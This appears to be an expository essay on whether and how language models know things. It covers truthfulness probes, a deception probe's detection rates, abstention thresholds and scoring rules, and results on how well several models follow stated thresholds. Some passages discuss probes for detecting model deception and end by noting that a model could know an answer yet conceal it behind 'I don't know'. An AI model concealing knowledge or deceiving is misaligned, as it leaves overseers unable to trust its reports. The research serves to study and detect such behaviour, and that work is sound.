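Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose to look for beliefs inside the model. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for each word. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a separate classifier that receives some of the activations, but not the sentence, and tries to tell whether the model represents the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling what the probe has found a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

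- Accuracy: the probe's readings are mostly right for facts that the model should have learned.
- Coherence: the readings are logically consistent, cover combinations of sentences, and do not change when a sentence is reworded.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the activations works for different topics.
- Use: the model relies on the representation when it produces its output.

High accuracy does not show that a probe detects truth, because other properties of a sentence can coincide with truth in the test data. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, but their dataset contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and none with "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even if the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. A probe that only detects whether a sentence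 connects things that usually occur together would fail in this way, because it would give the same reading for "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France".

Coherence is even easier to satisfy by accident. Burns and colleagues trained probes without labels, mainly by requiring consistent readings for a sentence and its negation. But sentences true in another possible world are just as consistent as those true in ours, so coherence alone cannot distinguish the actual world from the others. The probes also failed when sentences were reworded with negations.

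There is some evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false statements about cities can differ between positively and negatively worded ones. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this weak evidence, because better methods may find a common pattern that simple probes miss.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by editing its activations. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it then recommends a newspaper instead, the representation seems to have guided its advice. Marks and Tegmark ran a similar test by editing activations while a model judged whether statements were true. Outside such simple tasks, it is hard to predict how the model's behaviour should change, because a model also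 needs true beliefs to try to deceive someone.

Most research on whether probes work in new settings trains a probe on one dataset and tests it on another. If the probe fails, either it had learned the wrong feature or the model itself no longer separates true from false. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) distinguishes these cases by training a fresh probe for each new setting, using inputs that look increasingly unlike ordinary ones. If even the fresh probe fails, a badly chosen training set is no longer the explanation. The paper's subtitle states its conclusion, that truthfulness representations "rely on superficial resemblance". That is worse news than a failed probe, since it suggests that rewording a statement can affect the model's own ability to tell whether it is true. (If the fresh probes had succeeded, this would not have established uniformity, because each might have used a different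 direction.)

Probes for deception have performed better. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced one for the open model Llama 3.3 70B, using a logistic regression on the activations after layer 22. On a role-playing dataset, the probe scored a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one 96.3% of the time. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary responses, it caught 86.7% of deceptive responses.

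Whether this is good enough depends on how common deception is, just as the pedestrian detector's precision depended on how common pedestrians were. If 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, the probe catches about 87 of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only 8% of its alarms are correct.

The same researchers also evaluated truthfulness probes for Chinese models on a dataset that treats correct answers as honest and incorrect ones as dishonest. But a model is not being dishonest if it believes the wrong answer it gives. A probe may therefore score well on this dataset by detecting false answers rather than differences between what the model says and what it believes.

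### Answering only above a threshold

One can also specify knowledge by behaviour alone, without describing how the model represents it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They blame this partly on how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a random date scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores.

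Initial training on text also contributes to false statements. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model's rate of false statements about facts that follow no pattern is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If that share is 20% for birthdays, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but tests that reward guessing discourage this.

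Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the rule for any threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns more than declining on average when

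p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t because the pt terms cancel. Answering is therefore worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right, p, exceeds the threshold, t.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance scores −0.2. An equivalent rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p on average, so answering beats declining when p is above 0.75.

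The threshold should depend on the stakes, since a wrong capacity limit for a lift does more harm than a wrong guess at what an acronym means. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published guidelines only rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking fits every threshold t between 0 and 1, so it isn't precise enough for a tester to check.

The derivation assumes that the model's confidence equals p. Suppose the model is 90% confident in each of a group of answers, but only 60% of them are right. With t = 0.75, it will give all of them and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) therefore recommends reporting a measure of calibration with the score and the abstention rate. If a model's confidence is badly calibrated, its abstention rate does not show that it declines the questions it should.

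StatEL can express part of the requirement as answered ⊃ P_>0.75 correct. A model that follows the rule with accurate confidence will satisfy this formula, but a model that breaks the rule can also satisfy it, because the formula constrains only the average over all answers while the rule applies to each one. For example, if a model gives 90 answers that are certain to be right and 10 that each have a 20% chance of being right, about 92% of its answers are right, although it should have declined to give the 10 uncertain ones.

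### How well models follow the rule

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice independently and declines if it judges the answers inconsistent. The table shows the results for questions that did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong and declined answers follow from the published scores with penalties of 0 and 1.

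| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard cut Gemini's wrong answers by about two thirds, but Gemini would score lower with it if models were ranked by accuracy. All four models scored higher when the question stated the penalty of 1 for a wrong answer than when the same penalty applied but was not stated, and the safeguard raised their scores further.

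The models also declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so they would have done better to decline every question. A negative score means that the share of correct answers among those given was below the threshold. At 0.9, fewer than 90% of the answers were right, even though the question said that an answer should be more than 90% likely to be right.

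A high abstention rate can also be a misleading sign of caution, as Moon found with 12 saved versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, however, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the line rather than the threshold.

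A model with a flat rate could still be complying if it gave nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right, but its confidence would then be too low. Moon had each model rate its own answers and used labelled data to convert the ratings into probabilities. On average, 46% of the answers received a probability above 0.5, and 71% of those were right.

Without the extra line, the models' decisions were also inconsistent. A model whose confidence in an answer stays the same can consistently answer at a low threshold and decline at a higher one, but not the reverse. On average, the decisions for 13.5% of the questions broke this pattern, and for one version 40% did. Some of these reversals might be due to random variation or to the threshold changing the model's confidence.

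Moon then told the models how likely their answers were to be right, so they no longer had to judge this themselves. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), they scored 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points. The study is a single-author preprint that tested open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so its results may not hold for the leading models.

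*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a clearer response in Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers first measured the model's confidence in its answers and then gave it the option to abstain. With no stated threshold, it tended to answer when its confidence was above about 39%, though the shift from abstaining to answering was gradual. When they stated a threshold, the model gave its own confidence only about two thirds of the weight it should have, so if the threshold rose by 10 points, it needed about 15 points more confidence to remain equally willing to answer.

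Developers can instead apply the threshold outside the model, by showing an answer only if a separately calibrated confidence exceeds t. Raising t then can't increase the number of answers shown. But like the other statistical guarantees, the calibration can fail when the population of questions changes. Moon calibrated the confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another that also covered less popular subjects. At t = 0.75, the system scored worse than one that always abstains.

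### A state of the model or a summary of its behaviour

These tests reflect two views of what "the model knows p" means. On one view, the phrase refers to a state inside the model that helps produce its answers. On the other, it summarises how the model answers under certain conditions, regardless of how it produces those answers.

Herrmann and Levinstein defend the first view for language models, while granting that many theories of human belief do not need inner states. Decision theorists infer a person's beliefs from her choices, for example by seeing whether she would rather win a dollar if it rains or if it snows. Nobody can pay a language model for a good forecast, but researchers can read and edit all its activations, which they cannot do with a person. Researchers also want to detect deception, and a false answer alone does not show whether the model was mistaken or lying.

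Some sceptics deny that a language model has beliefs, on the grounds that it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and they came to track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this reply shows only that language models could have beliefs. They say that if no representation in a model meets their conditions for belief, talking about the model's beliefs would not be very useful.

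People who rely on a model mostly care about its answers, which supports the second view. If a model gives correct answers however the question is phrased, correctly states what follows from them, and declines to answer when it should, a user has little reason to deny that it knows something just because a probe found nothing. The probe may have been applied to the wrong part of the model. Austin's definition and the threshold rule both fit this view.

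Its weakness is that behaviour can change when knowledge presumably has not. Moon trained one model to abstain when its confidence was below a stated threshold, t. At t = 0.75 it answered only 1% of questions, but it answered over 93% when the prompt began with an instruction to keep the reply to a few words. The model surely did not learn thousands of facts from that instruction. Someone who holds the first view can say that the model's beliefs stayed the same and only its policy for expressing them changed. Under the second view, the claim has to include the conditions, so "knows p when asked in this format" and "knows p when asked to be brief" are separate requirements.

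The two views also lead to different tests. Testing a claim about behaviour requires a set of questions, a grader and a rule for declining, and the usual sampling bounds then apply. But the tester can check the claim only where she knows the right answers. Testing a claim about an inner state requires a probe that meets all four conditions, including use. If such a probe existed, researchers could use it to find out what a model believes about questions that nobody can answer yet, or to detect that a model is lying. But they can check a probe's accuracy only on settled facts, so relying on it elsewhere means assuming uniformity, the condition for which the evidence is weakest.

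Experts also disagree about whether language models have knowledge. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said that language models do not currently have knowledge and 11% said that they do. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. Both groups were more open to the idea that language models could have knowledge in theory. The most popular definition of knowledge among philosophers was the one based on intellectual virtue, which was also one of the two most popular among computer scientists, along with justified true belief. Both definitions concern why a model believes something, which current tests are least able to establish.

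The behavioural form seems the better choice for a developer who has to write a specification today, because she can state the questions, the threshold and the permitted error rate, and somebody else can repeat the test. But this form cannot support a claim that the model is honest, because a model that knows the answer and conceals it gives the same "I don't know" as one that never learned it.
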